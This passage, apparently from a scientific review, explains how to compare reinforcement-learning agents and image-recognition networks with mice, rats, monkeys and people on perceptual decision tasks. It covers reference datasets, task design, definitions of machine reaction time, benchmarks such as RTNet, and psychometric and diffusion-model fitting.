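None of these measures differed significantly between laboratories. A classifier trained to guess a mouse's laboratory from all three measures was correct 12% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. In the full task, mice facing a 0% contrast grating chose the right side 28.5 percentage points more often in blocks that favoured the right than in blocks that favoured the left, and this difference was also similar across laboratories.

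The mouse and monkey thresholds are defined differently. With no lapses or bias, σ is the contrast at which a mouse is right 92% of the time, whereas the monkeys' thresholds in the first section were for 82% correct. An agent's threshold is comparable with an animal's only if both were calculated with the same formula.

The spread between mice also depends on which mice were included. To count as proficient, a mouse needed a bias below 16% contrast, a threshold below 19% and lapse rates adding up to less than 0.2, in three consecutive sessions. For 60 of the 140 mice, the criteria were stricter in most respects. The averages above come from those same three sessions, so they exclude mice with strong biases or high lapse rates. This selection narrows the range between animals, which matters to anyone using that range to score an agent. The agreement between laboratories isn't just a result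 of this selection, because Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues still found it in sessions they had selected only for 80% accuracy on easy gratings.

The timing data are less useful. The median time from the grating's appearance to the feedback was 468 milliseconds, but this includes the time spent turning the wheel, and it did differ between laboratories. The grating also stays the same while the mouse looks at it, whereas each new frame of dots adds new evidence. The data are therefore better suited to comparing accuracy, bias and the influence of past trials than to testing for evidence accumulation.

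The mice tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had earned a reward, even in the basic task. Previous choices also bias how human observers accumulate evidence, and *Choice history biases evidence accumulation* uses diffusion models to examine whether the same is true of mice.

All 5 million choices are public, so a researcher can fit an agent and each mouse with the same code. The collaboration has since released recordings of neural activity from mice doing this task, which a researcher would need to test a claim about mechanism.

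### Rats and people watching dots

Rats can do the dot-motion task itself. In *Speed and accuracy in a visual motion discrimination task*, Reinagel, Mankin and Calhoun (2012) reported results from two male rats that watched 100 white dots and licked a water port on the side the dots were moving toward. One rat's accuracy rose from chance near 0% coherence to just over 80% at 100% coherence, and the rat began to detect the motion at 10 to 20% coherence. The monkeys were almost perfect at 25.6% coherence. The dots were probably small relative to what a rat can see, which may explain part of this gap.

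Difficulty only modestly affected the rats' timing. For one rat, 90% of responses came within 722 milliseconds at the highest coherences and within 860 milliseconds at the lowest, an increase of 19%. The monkeys' mean reaction time nearly doubled between their easiest and hardest trials. An agent that slowed down by a fifth on hard trials would therefore match this rat fairly well but the monkeys poorly.

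The rats could wait longer when they had a reason to. Each consecutive correct answer increased the next reward, and an error reset it to the minimum. After a winning streak, when an error would lose them the most reward, the rats slowed down considerably. Reinagel and colleagues suggest that the rats may have had little to gain by waiting longer when the motion was weak. In a separate test with random display durations, accuracy at 85% coherence improved with viewing time only up to about 200 milliseconds.

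In the species comparison described in the first section, Shevinsky and Reinagel measured how accuracy changes with reaction time when difficulty stays the same. They sorted trials of similar difficulty by reaction time and fitted a line to the accuracies. The rats' accuracy rose by an average of 16 percentage points for each extra second of reaction time, and the humans' fell by 16.

The slope of accuracy against response time can mislead if a subject's caution varies during a session. Slow trials would tend to come from cautious periods, when the subject is also more accurate, so accuracy would seem to rise with response time even if it didn't within any one period. To guard against this, the researchers compared each error with the most recent correct trial of the same coherence that was at least three trials earlier. The species still differed in the same way.

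The human slope also changed with the experimental conditions. The first 14 volunteers received a flat fee, and the first few had to work out the rules by trial and error. The next 55 earned money for correct answers and could see a leaderboard. The average slope was −0.06 per second in the first group and −0.16 in the second. The second group was also younger and took no psychiatric medication, so pay and instructions may not explain the whole difference. But a researcher who used only the first group would have compared the agent with a much flatter slope.

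One volunteer with unusually poor vision needed larger dots and higher coherence, and had a slope of +0.24, like a rat's. The species difference may therefore be partly due to eyesight. But the evidence for this comes from a single block of trials, and the comparison of neighbouring trials didn't support it. Rats also became less like humans when the task was made easier, because the gap between their errors and their correct answers widened as coherence rose.

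The rats and people being compared had very different experience. The rats had weeks of training and worked for water, while most of the people had a few minutes of instruction. The dots shown to the rats were also larger and faster.

### Three species on one task

Chakravarty and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species framework for investigating perceptual evidence accumulation*, tried to remove the difference in instructions as well. They tested 95 mice, 21 rats and 18 people aged 11 to 17 on a task with flashes of light. Every 100 milliseconds a flash could appear on the left or right, with an 80% chance on the correct side and 20% on the other. The flashes continued until the subject answered. Mice and rats answered by poking their noses into one of two ports for sugar water. Without being told the rule, the people played an online game in which an alien spaceship flashed beside an asteroid,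 and a correct click destroyed the asteroid and earned points.

Humans were the most accurate and mice the least. Mice were also the fastest, while rats and humans took about equally long. In all three species, accuracy rose with response time at first, peaking between 0.7 and 1 second. The researchers fitted drift diffusion models to each subject's choices and response times. Humans had the highest thresholds and the steepest average slope, and mice had the lowest of both. A model whose threshold falls during the trial fitted the rodent data better than one with a fixed threshold, but it didn't improve the fit for humans.

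They then simulated an observer that counted flashes perfectly to find the response time that would earn the most reward per minute, given how long each species took to start a new trial. Rats answered close to that time. Humans answered later, which favoured accuracy, and mice answered earlier. A further analysis suggested that mice switched between following the flashes and favouring the left or the right. A single strategy better described the choices of rats and humans.

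eLife published the preprint with three reviews. The first reviewer's main objection was that the researchers had not tested other models before concluding that all three species accumulate evidence. Stine and colleagues (2020) note that a subject's strategy is especially uncertain in animals, which have to learn the task without explicit instructions.

The objection matters in this task because a single flash is a good guide to the correct answer. In the rodent version, one flash appeared in every 100-millisecond step, and an animal that followed a single flash would be right 80% of the time. Counting three flashes would raise that to 90%, and counting five would raise it to 94%. An animal that guessed on its fastest trials and followed one flash on the others would be more accurate on slower trials without ever adding up flashes.

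The reviewers also noted that the task had only one level of difficulty, which may have been harder for some species than for others. The rodents had to move their bodies between ports while the people only clicked, so part of the difference in timing could come from the distance a small animal has to travel. When the researchers fitted the model to simulated data, they couldn't recover some of its parameters. eLife published the preprint unrevised, without a reply from the researchers, who had not shared their data or code when the reviewers wrote. The researchers do acknowledge in the paper that rewards, session lengths and surroundings differed between species.

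Its results also conflict with those from the dots. Human accuracy rose with response time for flashes and fell for dots. Rats' errors were about as fast as their correct answers for flashes, but faster for dots. Whether humans make slow errors therefore depends on the task. Rankings of species aren't stable either. Jaramillo and Zador (2014), in *Mice and rats achieve similar levels of performance*, trained both rodents to sort sounds into two categories whose boundary kept changing. The two species reached similarly high accuracy. Rats learned faster on average, but some mice learned as fast as the average rat.

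### Why averages mislead

An average curve may not describe any animal in the group. For example, two mice might both have a threshold of 10% contrast and never lapse, but one has a bias of 10% contrast toward the left and the other an equal bias toward the right. Averaging their choices gives a curve centred on zero that reaches the 92% level only at about 17% contrast. An agent that matched this curve would look like an unbiased mouse with poor eyesight and resemble neither animal. The biases in the laboratory mice averaged 0.3% with a standard deviation of 8.4%, so opposite biases could realistically cancel in their average curve.

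Averaging over one animal's trials can also mislead. The rat that got just over 80% right at the highest coherences answered too soon on some trials, which made its lapse rate seem high. When it took more than half a second, it made no errors at 85% coherence and above.

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They used data from 37 of the International Brain Laboratory's mice, limited to the first 90 trials of each session, when the grating was equally likely to appear on either side. The usual model of lapses assumes that whether the animal pays attention is random and independent on each trial. They instead used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the animal is always in one of several unobserved states and tends to stay in the same state from one trial to the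 next. Each state has its own rule for combining the grating, a side preference, the previous choice and the previous correct side.

Three states described most of the mice well. In the engaged state, choices depended mainly on the grating. In the other two, the biased states, the mouse strongly favoured the left or the right. One mouse chose correctly on 80% of trials overall, 90% when engaged and about 60% in either biased state. The median mouse was engaged for 69% of trials. Engaged runs typically lasted 24 trials and biased runs 12 or 13. The mouse changed state at least once in 83% of sessions.

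To see how this produces an apparent lapse rate, suppose a mouse is engaged for an average of 48 trials at a time, then spends an average of 12 trials turning the wheel in only one direction, which varies from one stretch to the next. The mouse is engaged on 80% of trials, and on the rest it is right half the time by luck.

| Difficulty | Accuracy when engaged | Accuracy when always choosing one side | Accuracy over all trials |
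|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Hard | 70% | 50% | 66% |
| Moderate | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| Very easy | 100% | 50% | 90% |

The last column levels off at 90%, so a standard fit would give a lapse rate of 10%. But the mouse makes no errors on easy trials while it is engaged. An agent that chose at random on a fifth of its trials would have the same psychometric curve.

The order of the errors distinguishes the random agent from the mouse. The random agent has a 10% chance of an error on any easy trial, whatever happened before. When the mouse makes an error on an easy trial, it has stopped following the grating. It has an 11/12 chance of still being in that state on the next trial, where it would be wrong half the time, so the chance of a second error is about 46%. A file that lists the trials in order preserves this difference, which a psychometric curve discards.

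The evidence that real mice behave like this is fairly strong. The three-state model predicted held-out choices better than the usual lapse model for all 37 mice, by 2.8 percentage points on average. It also did better than a model in which the mouse's strategy drifts gradually. Response times, which Ashwood and colleagues hadn't used to find the states, differed between engaged and biased periods in every mouse. The number of states is less certain. Four or five states fitted slightly better, but the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches*, which also analyses the blocks in the full task, finds two engaged and two biased states. Mice tended to use the left-biased strategies when the left was favoured. A side preference can earn reward in these blocks, so a biased state isn't always a sign of inattention.

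People also switch between states. When 27 people judged which of two dot displays moved more coherently, a model with two or three states described 24 of them better than the lapse model did. They were fairly attentive in both of their two states, but the states had opposite biases. This task differed from the mouse task, so the results don't establish a species difference. They also fit poorly with the three-species study, in which one state was enough to describe humans.

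### Checking a reference set

The larger datasets in this section differ in how well they would serve as a reference.

| Source | Subjects | Trial-level data | Response times | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues | 140 mice | Public | Include turning the wheel | Automated schedule, sessions recorded |
| Shevinsky and Reinagel | 19 rats, 69 humans | On request | From trial request to response | Weeks for rats, brief instructions for most humans |
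| Chakravarty and colleagues | 95 mice, 21 rats, 18 humans | Not shared at the time of review | Include moving to a port or clicking | Weeks for rodents, minutes for humans |

Before fitting an agent to any animal data, a researcher should check the following:

- The data list every trial in its original order, with the stimulus, the choice and the outcome. Without the order, nobody can tell clustered errors from scattered ones or measure how one choice affects the next.
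- There are several individuals, each with enough trials for a separate curve. Two monkeys are enough to show that an effect exists, but they say little about how much monkeys vary. The report should also state how many animals failed to learn and what rule excluded them.
- Reaction times are available for errors as well as correct answers, and the start and end of the measured interval are clear. A time that ends with a lick, a wheel turn or a walk to a port contains different amounts of movement.
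- Difficulty covers the range from chance to near-perfect performance for that species. A single level can't show whether a subject has poor sight, a low threshold or a high lapse rate.
- The training history is known, including the order of the stages, the rewards and penalties, and any instructions. In the basic mouse task, an error on an easy grating often led to a repeat of the same trial, so switching sides after an error paid off. An agent trained without those repeats has no reason to learn that habit. Even identical training leaves room for variety: *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* describes 40 mice that faced an unchanged task from the first day. They took diverse routes to expertise, and ten never reached 70% accuracy.

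## Giving the agent the same task and defining its reaction time

After choosing a set of animal data, researchers have to give the agent the task that produced it. They can't copy the task exactly, because a network has no gaze to hold, no thirst and no hand to move, so they have to find a substitute for each. A poor substitute can make the agent's behavior resemble the animal's for reasons other than learning, or remove a resemblance that the agent did learn.

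### Pixels or a noisy number

Wispinski and colleagues gave their agents images of 55 by 55 pixels with seven dots in each. On every frame, each dot independently carried the signal with a probability equal to the coherence. At 6.4% coherence, 63% of frames have no dot carrying the signal, so the display itself is a large source of noise. The 13 people in the same study saw five or six dots per frame, calculated from the dot density, so the agents' display was not unusually sparse.

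In *Sequential sampling without comparison to boundary through model-free reinforcement learning*, Esmaily, Moran and colleagues (2024) replaced the dots with numbers. At each step, their agent received one number, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.4 times the coherence, and added it to a running total. It learned from rewards which totals to act on. Its accuracy and mean reaction time were close to those predicted by the formulas of Palmer and colleagues with thresholds of about ±20, although the agent had no built-in threshold.

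This agent only had to learn when to stop. The researchers had built in the running total. They had also made evidence proportional to coherence, an assumption that Palmer and colleagues had to test on people. The match therefore helps explain how a threshold could arise from rewards, but it can't support a claim about seeing motion. An agent that receives pixels has to learn more, so a match means more, but the agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to its decisions, such as poor acuity.

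Details of the display can affect a network in ways they don't affect an animal. Leibo and colleagues found that UNREAL learned to look at a large letter faster than at a small one. They suggest this is because the network applies the same weights across the whole image, so a target covering more pixels produces larger learning steps. When a large letter worth one point appeared with a small one worth two, UNREAL tended to settle on the large one. If the two choice targets in a dot task differed in size, an agent could develop a side preference that looked like an animal's bias.

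### How long a step lasts

An agent's time passes in steps, and the researcher decides how much of the stimulus each step contains. In the main version of Wispinski and colleagues' task, the display ran at 60 frames per second and the network processed each frame once, so a step was a sixtieth of a second. They also trained agents that made three passes per frame, and the results didn't differ qualitatively. This check is useful because a chronometric curve that changed shape with the number of passes per frame would partly reflect the choice of step.

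Each input contained the latest four frames, the minimum needed to show the signal dots moving in a display built like the monkeys'. The agent's reaction time therefore includes its first three steps, or 50 milliseconds, when it cannot yet have seen the signal dots move.

Esmaily and colleagues defined a step as one millisecond. With thresholds at ±20, the formulas give an average of 400 steps at zero coherence and 98 at 51.2%. These look like plausible decision times only because each step was labelled a millisecond. Labelling it two milliseconds would have doubled all the times without changing the agent.

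Animals also differ from most agents in how processing overlaps with the stimulus. *Time^2* (2026) separates stimulus time, when a piece of information arrives, from processing time, how long the brain has been working on it. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, usually take in and process information at the same rate. Nobody has yet established whether these networks sample information over time as people do. In the dot task, an agent can use every frame up to its answer, but a monkey can't use the last frames before its eyes move, because information from those frames hasn't yet reached the parts of the brain that make the decision.

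### Waiting and its cost

An agent that watches a clip of fixed length and then chooses left or right has the same reaction time on every trial. It needs a third action, "wait", to have a chronometric curve, and both of these agents had it.

The agent also needs a reason to answer before the trial ends. If waiting carries no penalty, the best policy is to watch every display until the trial ends, since more evidence never makes the agent's choices worse. An agent that answers earlier does so because of some accident of training. In either case, its chronometric curve doesn't show how it weighs evidence against time.

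One solution is to penalize each wait. Esmaily and colleagues gave 20 points for a correct answer, −50 for an error and −1 for each wait, and each step of delay also reduced the value of later points by 10%. Waiting forever therefore loses 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points, while a pure guess loses 15 on average. An agent less than 57% sure of the direction scores better by never answering. This may explain why, when the researchers put too low a limit on the running total, the agent waited at every total it could reach, in a state of "perpetual anticipation and paralysis".

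The other solution is to rely on discounting alone. A reward that is n steps away counts for γⁿ of its value, where γ, the discount rate, is slightly below 1. A higher γ makes the agent more patient, and Wispinski and colleagues found that it made their agents slower and more accurate.

The accumulation model can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Let v be the slope kC, A the threshold and r the discount per second, which is −60 log γ at 60 steps per second. If a correct answer earns one point and an error earns none, the expected discounted reward on a trial is

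exp(vA) / (2 cosh(A√(v² + 2r)))

With r = 0, this is the accuracy formula from the first section, and accuracy keeps increasing with the threshold. With any discounting, there is a best threshold, which the table gives for an agent with the monkeys' approximate sensitivity (k = 13.7), averaged over the six usual coherences. Half of the zero-coherence trials count as correct.

| Discount rate per step | Time for a reward to lose half its value | Best threshold | Correct | Mean decision time |
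|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.2 s | 0.45 | 76% | 0.16 s |
| 0.996 | 2.9 s | 0.7 | 81% | 0.34 s |
| 0.999 | 11.6 s | 1.4 | 86% | 1.07 s |

The middle row reproduces the threshold that came close to the monkeys' data. A researcher who tries several discount rates and reports the best match has in effect fitted the threshold, and should count it as a fitted parameter. The discount rate also has to be adjusted for the step rate. At 180 steps per second, a discount rate of 0.99 halves the value of a reward in 0.38 seconds, so keeping the discount per second the same as at 60 steps per second requires the cube root, about 0.9967.

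Small rewards for other behaviour also matter. Wispinski and colleagues give the reward for answering before or after the dots as −0.1 in a figure caption but +0.1 in their methods. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which is right, because +0.1 would reward an agent for answering before the dots appeared.

Copying the animal's rewards exactly doesn't guarantee the same incentives. Roitman and Shadlen withheld the monkeys' drink until at least 0.8 seconds after stimulus onset. An agent with no reason to hurry except discounting would gain nothing by answering sooner, so it should watch for about 0.8 seconds even on the easiest trials. The monkeys answered those after 0.42 seconds, presumably because they had some other reason to answer early. An agent given the exact reward schedule could therefore behave less like the monkeys than an agent given a looser copy.

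### Training on the task

Reinforcement-learning agents learn the task much as laboratory monkeys do, but an agent that first learned something else, such as naming objects or predicting text, is more like a human volunteer who has just read the instructions. Either kind of agent can be compared fairly with subjects that have a similar learning history.

Researchers must also choose how long to train the agent. In Esmaily and colleagues' simulations, the totals at which the agent answered started near zero and moved away from it over 2,400 trials, with some reversals. The agent would therefore answer quickly on little evidence if tested early, but more slowly and accurately if tested later. Researchers should fix the stopping point in advance, for example by using the accuracy criterion that the animals had to meet.

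The most important choice is what the agent learns from. If researchers train it to reproduce the animals' choices or reaction times, a match on those measures only shows that the training worked. A match is more informative if the agent learned only from rewards or correct labels.

### Sources of randomness

During training, the networks of Wispinski and colleagues chose each action at random according to a set of probabilities. During testing, the networks always took the most probable action. They also had no internal noise, so an identical sequence of dots would always produce the same answer at the same moment, and all the variation in their test behaviour came from the display.

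Random actions left on during testing cause lapses and distort the chronometric curve. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance on each step of answering at random. On an easy trial that would otherwise take 15 steps, it answers at random 14% of the time and half of those answers are wrong, so its error rate on easy trials is 7%, not far from the 9.5% of the laboratory mice. On a hard trial that would otherwise take 60 steps, it answers at random 45% of the time, which shortens reaction times where they should be longest and flattens the chronometric curve. Researchers can detect this noise by showing the agent the same dots several times.

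### Software for setting the same task

Much reinforcement-learning software uses an interface called Gymnasium, in which one function starts a trial and another accepts an action and returns the next observation and reward. NeuroGym is an open-source collection of neuroscience tasks in this style. *rewardGym* (Steinkamp, Meder and Hulme, 2025) extends the approach to human experiments. It represents a task as a graph of decision points linked by actions, and can use the same graph to run simulated agents or, with pictures and timings added, an experiment with people. It saves the data from both in the same format.

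Using one task description for the person and the agent prevents accidental differences in rewards or trial structure. However, the person sees pictures, while the agent receives only the label of its current state. The program supports only agents that store values in a table, not deep networks, and its six tasks don't include dot motion.

### Four definitions of a machine's reaction time

Researchers can define an agent's reaction time in at least four ways. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, the unit of text that language models generate.

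| Definition | What it measures | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps before acting | How much of the stimulus the agent took in | The agent does its difficult processing within a single step |
| Internal processing steps until a confidence threshold | How much computation an input needed | The researcher fitted the threshold to the animal's times, or only a few values are possible |
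| Reasoning tokens | How much a language model wrote before answering | Length reflects writing habits or settings more than difficulty |
| Clock time | How long the answer took on particular equipment | Hardware, server load or network delays vary |

Measuring reaction time in environment steps works well for the dot task because each step brings new evidence. It works less well for visual search because an agent such as UNREAL can process the whole image in a single step.

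The number of reasoning tokens can be a poor measure of deliberation, because a model may use many of them to restate the question, or do most of its processing before writing any. A token count also doesn't specify what the stimulus does while the model writes. If the dots stop, extra tokens allow more processing but add no evidence. If the dots keep moving, a model that receives only occasional screenshots misses most of the motion.

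Clock time, the standard measure of reaction time in animals, is usually a poor measure for a network that does the same calculations for every input. Any variation in it comes from the computer, and the same network would make the same decisions in half the time on a chip twice as fast. Clock time does matter when the display doesn't pause for the agent, because a slow agent then acts on outdated frames.

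### Recurrent image-recognition networks

Image-recognition research has made the most use of the second definition, internal processing steps. A standard image-recognition network does the same amount of calculation for every picture, so it has no reaction time until researchers give it a way to stop early.

*Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy* (Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2020) defines reaction time for a network whose layers feed their output back into themselves. The network processes the same picture in repeated cycles and produces a set of category probabilities after each one. The entropy of these probabilities is high when they are spread over many categories and zero when one category has a probability of 1. The network stops when entropy falls below a threshold, and its reaction time is the number of cycles it has run. A lower threshold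 makes it slower and more accurate.

Twenty people then sorted 96 photographs into animate and inanimate objects while the researchers timed them. The researchers chose the entropy threshold that gave the highest correlation between the network's times and people's, then tested it on people and photographs they hadn't used to choose it. The recurrent network trained on ecoset, a collection of images meant to resemble what people recognise in daily life, predicted human times better than every feedforward network did. One of the feedforward networks did the same sequence of calculations but used separate weights for each cycle, so it had 212.7 million weights, compared with the recurrent network's 28.9 million. Still, no network predicted a person's times as well as other people's times did.

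The network had no random noise to average out, and Spoerer and colleagues attribute its long reaction times to the extra computation that difficult pictures need. Reaction times can therefore rise with difficulty and correlate with human reaction times even in a system that doesn't accumulate noisy samples.

### RTNet: sixty networks and sixty people

In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) put the noise in the network's connection weights and added an accumulator. Each weight in RTNet is a probability distribution. Each time RTNet processes a picture, it draws a new set of weights, scores each possible answer and adds the scores to running totals. It answers when one total reaches a threshold. Its reaction time is the number of times it processes the picture before answering, which averaged 6.5 and ranged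 from 1 to 35.

Sixty people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8, each shown for 300 milliseconds under light or heavy visual noise. In some blocks they aimed for speed and in others for accuracy. They saw each of 480 pictures twice. The researchers trained 60 copies of RTNet from different starting weights to analyse people and networks in the same way.

They looked for six signatures:

- The same picture can get different answers on different occasions.
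- Pressure to be fast shortens reaction times and lowers accuracy.
- Harder pictures get slower and less accurate answers.
- Reaction times have a long tail of slow responses, whose shape changes with the condition.
- Correct answers are faster than errors.
- Confidence is higher for correct answers.

RTNet showed all six, while the three rival networks, BLNet, MSDNet and CNet, each lacked at least two. BLNet is the recurrent network of Spoerer and colleagues, retrained on digits. MSDNet can produce an answer after any of its layers, and CNet delays the signals between groups of layers so that its answer improves over several steps. The last three columns of the table show how well each network predicted people's responses to individual pictures. They give the network's correlation with a person as a percentage of that person's correlation with the other 59 people.

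| | Slower on hard pictures | Accuracy | Reaction time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 of 60 | | | |
| RTNet | 58 of 60 | 62.5% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| BLNet | 59 of 60 | 0% | 64.4% | 54.1% |
| MSDNet | 36 of 60 | 16.1% | 50% | 51.3% |
| CNet | 23 of 60 | 16.1% | 20.3% | 40.5% |

The predictions for individual pictures are stronger evidence than the signatures, because nobody had fitted RTNet to the reaction times for particular digits. Rafiei and colleagues had adjusted the noise and thresholds of every network to match people's average accuracy, so that agreement was by design. They also gave RTNet its random weights and accumulator, and they describe its success with the signatures as "hardly surprising" given its similarity to older models of human decisions. Those older models, however, can't take a picture as input.

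RTNet predicted the group's reaction times better than any single participant did, but averaging over 60 copies of the network removed much of the noise that one person's data contain. RTNet was also less variable than people, changing its answer to a repeated picture 20% of the time, compared with 36% for people. The researchers could have raised the network's figure by making its weights more variable, but chose not to.

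### A benchmark with imposed deadlines

In *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, Subramanian, Price and colleagues (2025) fixed when subjects responded. They asked 148 people online to sort photographs into 16 categories and to click their answer at a beep. The beep came 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds after the picture appeared, with one delay per block of trials. Some people saw colour and greyscale pictures, and others saw pictures with added noise or blur. Fixing the response time makes the benefit of extra time easier to see, because when subjects choose when to answer, their slow trials tend to be the difficult ones.

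The researchers compared people with four types of network, each of which could answer after one to five steps. A step was a cycle in the recurrent network, an early exit in MSDNet and SCAN, and an output in CNet. People's accuracy rose gradually with time, from near chance to about 75%. CNet matched this rise most closely, and it was the only type whose accuracy across categories had a correlation above 0.5 with people's. The recurrent network, a type that Spoerer and colleagues had introduced, did worst overall. With noise or blur, CNet's best accuracy fell as low as 20% of people's accuracy without a deadline, while people's best accuracy under the deadlines never fell below 40% of that level.

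This ranking nearly reverses the one from the digit experiment, where CNet was the worst predictor of reaction times and BLNet the second best. The benchmark measured how accuracy grows with the time allowed, while the digit experiment measured which pictures take longer if subjects choose when to respond. CNet also had an advantage in the benchmark because its training tolerated more error in early answers than in late ones, which directly encouraged a gradual rise in accuracy. A claim that one type of network has human-like timing should therefore specify the task and the definition of time.

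Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether their steps were a fair measure of computation by correlating the step number with the number of arithmetic operations. The correlation was 0.70 for SCAN, 0.72 for MSDNet, 0.94 for the recurrent network and 0.96 for CNet. They interpreted all four relationships as near-linear. But any five numbers that never decrease have a correlation of at least 0.71 with the sequence 1 to 5, even if the whole increase comes in one jump. The values for SCAN and MSDNet are about as low as they could be, so their steps may represent very unequal amounts of computation.

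Matching steps to milliseconds has a similar weakness. The researchers paired the five steps with the five beeps in order, but the first two beeps are 400 milliseconds apart and the rest are 200 apart. Many people also had too little time to click by the 500-millisecond beep, so part of the later rise in human accuracy comes from having enough time to move the mouse, which networks don't have to do.

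*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) examined VGGT, a vision model that infers three-dimensional shape from several views. VGGT always runs through all its layers, so the researchers looked for the layer at which it had effectively solved each trial. People's mean reaction times rose by about 31 milliseconds per layer, from 3.2 seconds on the trials that VGGT solved earliest to 4.2 seconds on the slowest group. The correlation was 0.80 across groups of trials and 0.16 after the researchers controlled for the model's confidence. The two can't be compared directly, because the second seems to come from single trials, where correlations are usually lower. The second correlation still suggests that depth of processing predicts a little of people's reaction times beyond general difficulty.

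### Why shapes compare better than absolute times

Agents usually answer much faster than animals when their steps are converted into time. Wispinski and colleagues attribute their agents' short reaction times to the lack of neural and motor delays. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the human retina takes about 70 milliseconds, and planning and making a keyboard response takes several hundred more.

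Because of those delays, ratios of reaction times are as misleading as the times themselves. The monkeys' mean reaction time was 0.83 seconds at zero coherence and 0.42 seconds at 51.2%, including about 0.34 seconds of non-decision time. An agent with the same decision process and no delays would take 0.49 and 0.08 seconds. It would seem five times as fast as the monkeys on easy trials but less than twice as fast on the hardest. Its slowest time would be six times its fastest, while the monkeys' slowest was only twice their fastest. Only the difference between the two times, 0.41 seconds, would be the same for the agent and the monkeys.

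Within one session, the delays and the length of a step are roughly constant. The delays shift the chronometric curve up or down and the step length stretches it, but neither changes its shape. How far each reaction time lies between the fastest and the slowest can describe that shape. At 12.8% coherence, the monkeys were 63% of the way from their fastest time to their slowest. The formulas give 67% for Esmaily and colleagues' agent, whatever the length of its steps.

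If the agent and the animal watch the same display at the same frame rate, each step has a known duration, which fixes the stretch and leaves only the constant delay to fit. An agent whose curve then has the right shape but covers a tenth of the animal's range has failed to match the animal. In networks that process still pictures, a step has no known duration, so researchers have to fit both the delay and the stretch, which makes a match easier to get.

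The argument also assumes that the response takes equally long in every condition. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compared a network's processing time with reaction times from 514,200 trials in which people clicked one of ten labels arranged around a picture. Finding the label and moving the mouse probably added about a second to typical times of one to two seconds. If some labels are quicker to find or reach than others, the reaction times reflect that difference as well as the difficulty of the picture. For the 60% of pictures that people answered fastest, the correlation between reaction time and the network's processing time was 0.15. Eye movements to two targets at equal distances, as in the monkey task, largely avoid this problem.

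## Fitting the curves and scoring the match

After animals and an agent have done the same task, the researcher has a stimulus, a choice and a reaction time for each trial. To score the match, the researcher reduces the trials from each animal and the agent to the same few numbers, then checks whether the agent differs from the animals by more than the animals differ from each other.

### Fitting the psychometric function

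The curve that described the mice's choices also works for dots, with signed coherence in place of contrast. This version uses a logistic function instead of erf:

P(right) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) / (1 + exp(−β(c − μ)))

Here c is the coherence, negative for leftward motion, and β sets the slope. The bias μ and the lapse rates γ and λ are defined as before. With no bias or lapses, the curve is the accumulation model's accuracy formula with β equal to 2Ak, and the subject is 75% correct at a coherence of 1.10/β and 82% correct at 1.52/β.

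The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, finds the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. It is very sensitive to errors on easy trials. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer who does six blocks of 50 trials and makes no errors at the strongest stimulus level until the last trial, when the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. If the researcher has fixed the lapse rate at zero, the error on this one trial out of 300 cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A curve that reaches 100% implies that errors on easy trials are almost impossible, so the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate the error. When the lapse rate can vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope only changes from 1.045 to 1.062.

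The upper limit of 0.06 on the lapse rate suits attentive people. Wichmann and Hill suggest encouraging or replacing an observer who lapses more often. The laboratory mice made errors on 9.5% of easy gratings, so under this limit some of their lapses would make the fitted slope shallower. A researcher comparing an agent with mice should raise the limit and use the same one for both.

*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* separates lapses from poor sensitivity by counting as lapses only the errors that remain where the fitted curve levels off. It keeps the lapse terms only if they improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. *Psychophysical measurements in children* defines the lapse rate differently, as the share of trials on which the subject wasn't attending. Half of the guesses on those trials are right, so a 5% lapse rate by that definition lowers the top of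 the curve to 97.5%, which is a lapse rate of 2.5% in the formula above.

### Summarising the reaction times

The chronometric curve shows only the mean reaction time at each coherence. To compare distributions, the researcher also calculates quantiles, such as the times by which 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of responses have occurred, separately for correct answers and errors.

The rats and humans tested by Shevinsky and Reinagel both had a minimum reaction time of about half a second, a median of about one second and a 95th percentile of about three seconds. An agent with those values would match either species, so distinguishing them requires the reaction times of errors, which were fast in rats and slow in humans.

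The researcher should compare the mean response times of errors and correct answers separately at each coherence. Subjects make most of their errors on weak motion, where all their responses are slow, so pooling the trials makes errors look slower than correct answers even if the two are equally fast at each coherence. For example, the accumulation model with the monkeys' approximate parameters (A = 0.7, k = 13.7) gives errors and correct answers the same mean time at every coherence, but when the five coherences above zero are pooled, its errors average 0.79 seconds and its correct answers 0.63.

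Estimating a reaction-time distribution takes more trials than estimating a mean. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks* mentions an early study of these distributions that collected over 1,000 trials per condition from each participant. An agent can usually run that many, but much of the published animal data may have too few trials to use.

### Fitting both curves with one model

The drift diffusion model predicts accuracy p and mean reaction time T at each coherence from the sensitivity k, the threshold distance A and the non-decision time. A joint fit looks for the three values that maximise this sum over all coherences:

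(correct trials) × log p + (errors) × log(1 − p) − (observed mean time − T)² / (2 × SE²)

The first two terms are larger when the model makes the observed choices probable. The third is a penalty for the difference between the predicted and observed mean reaction times, measured in units of the observed mean's standard error, SE. If the subject has a bias or lapses, the researcher adds bias or lapse terms to p as in the psychometric function.

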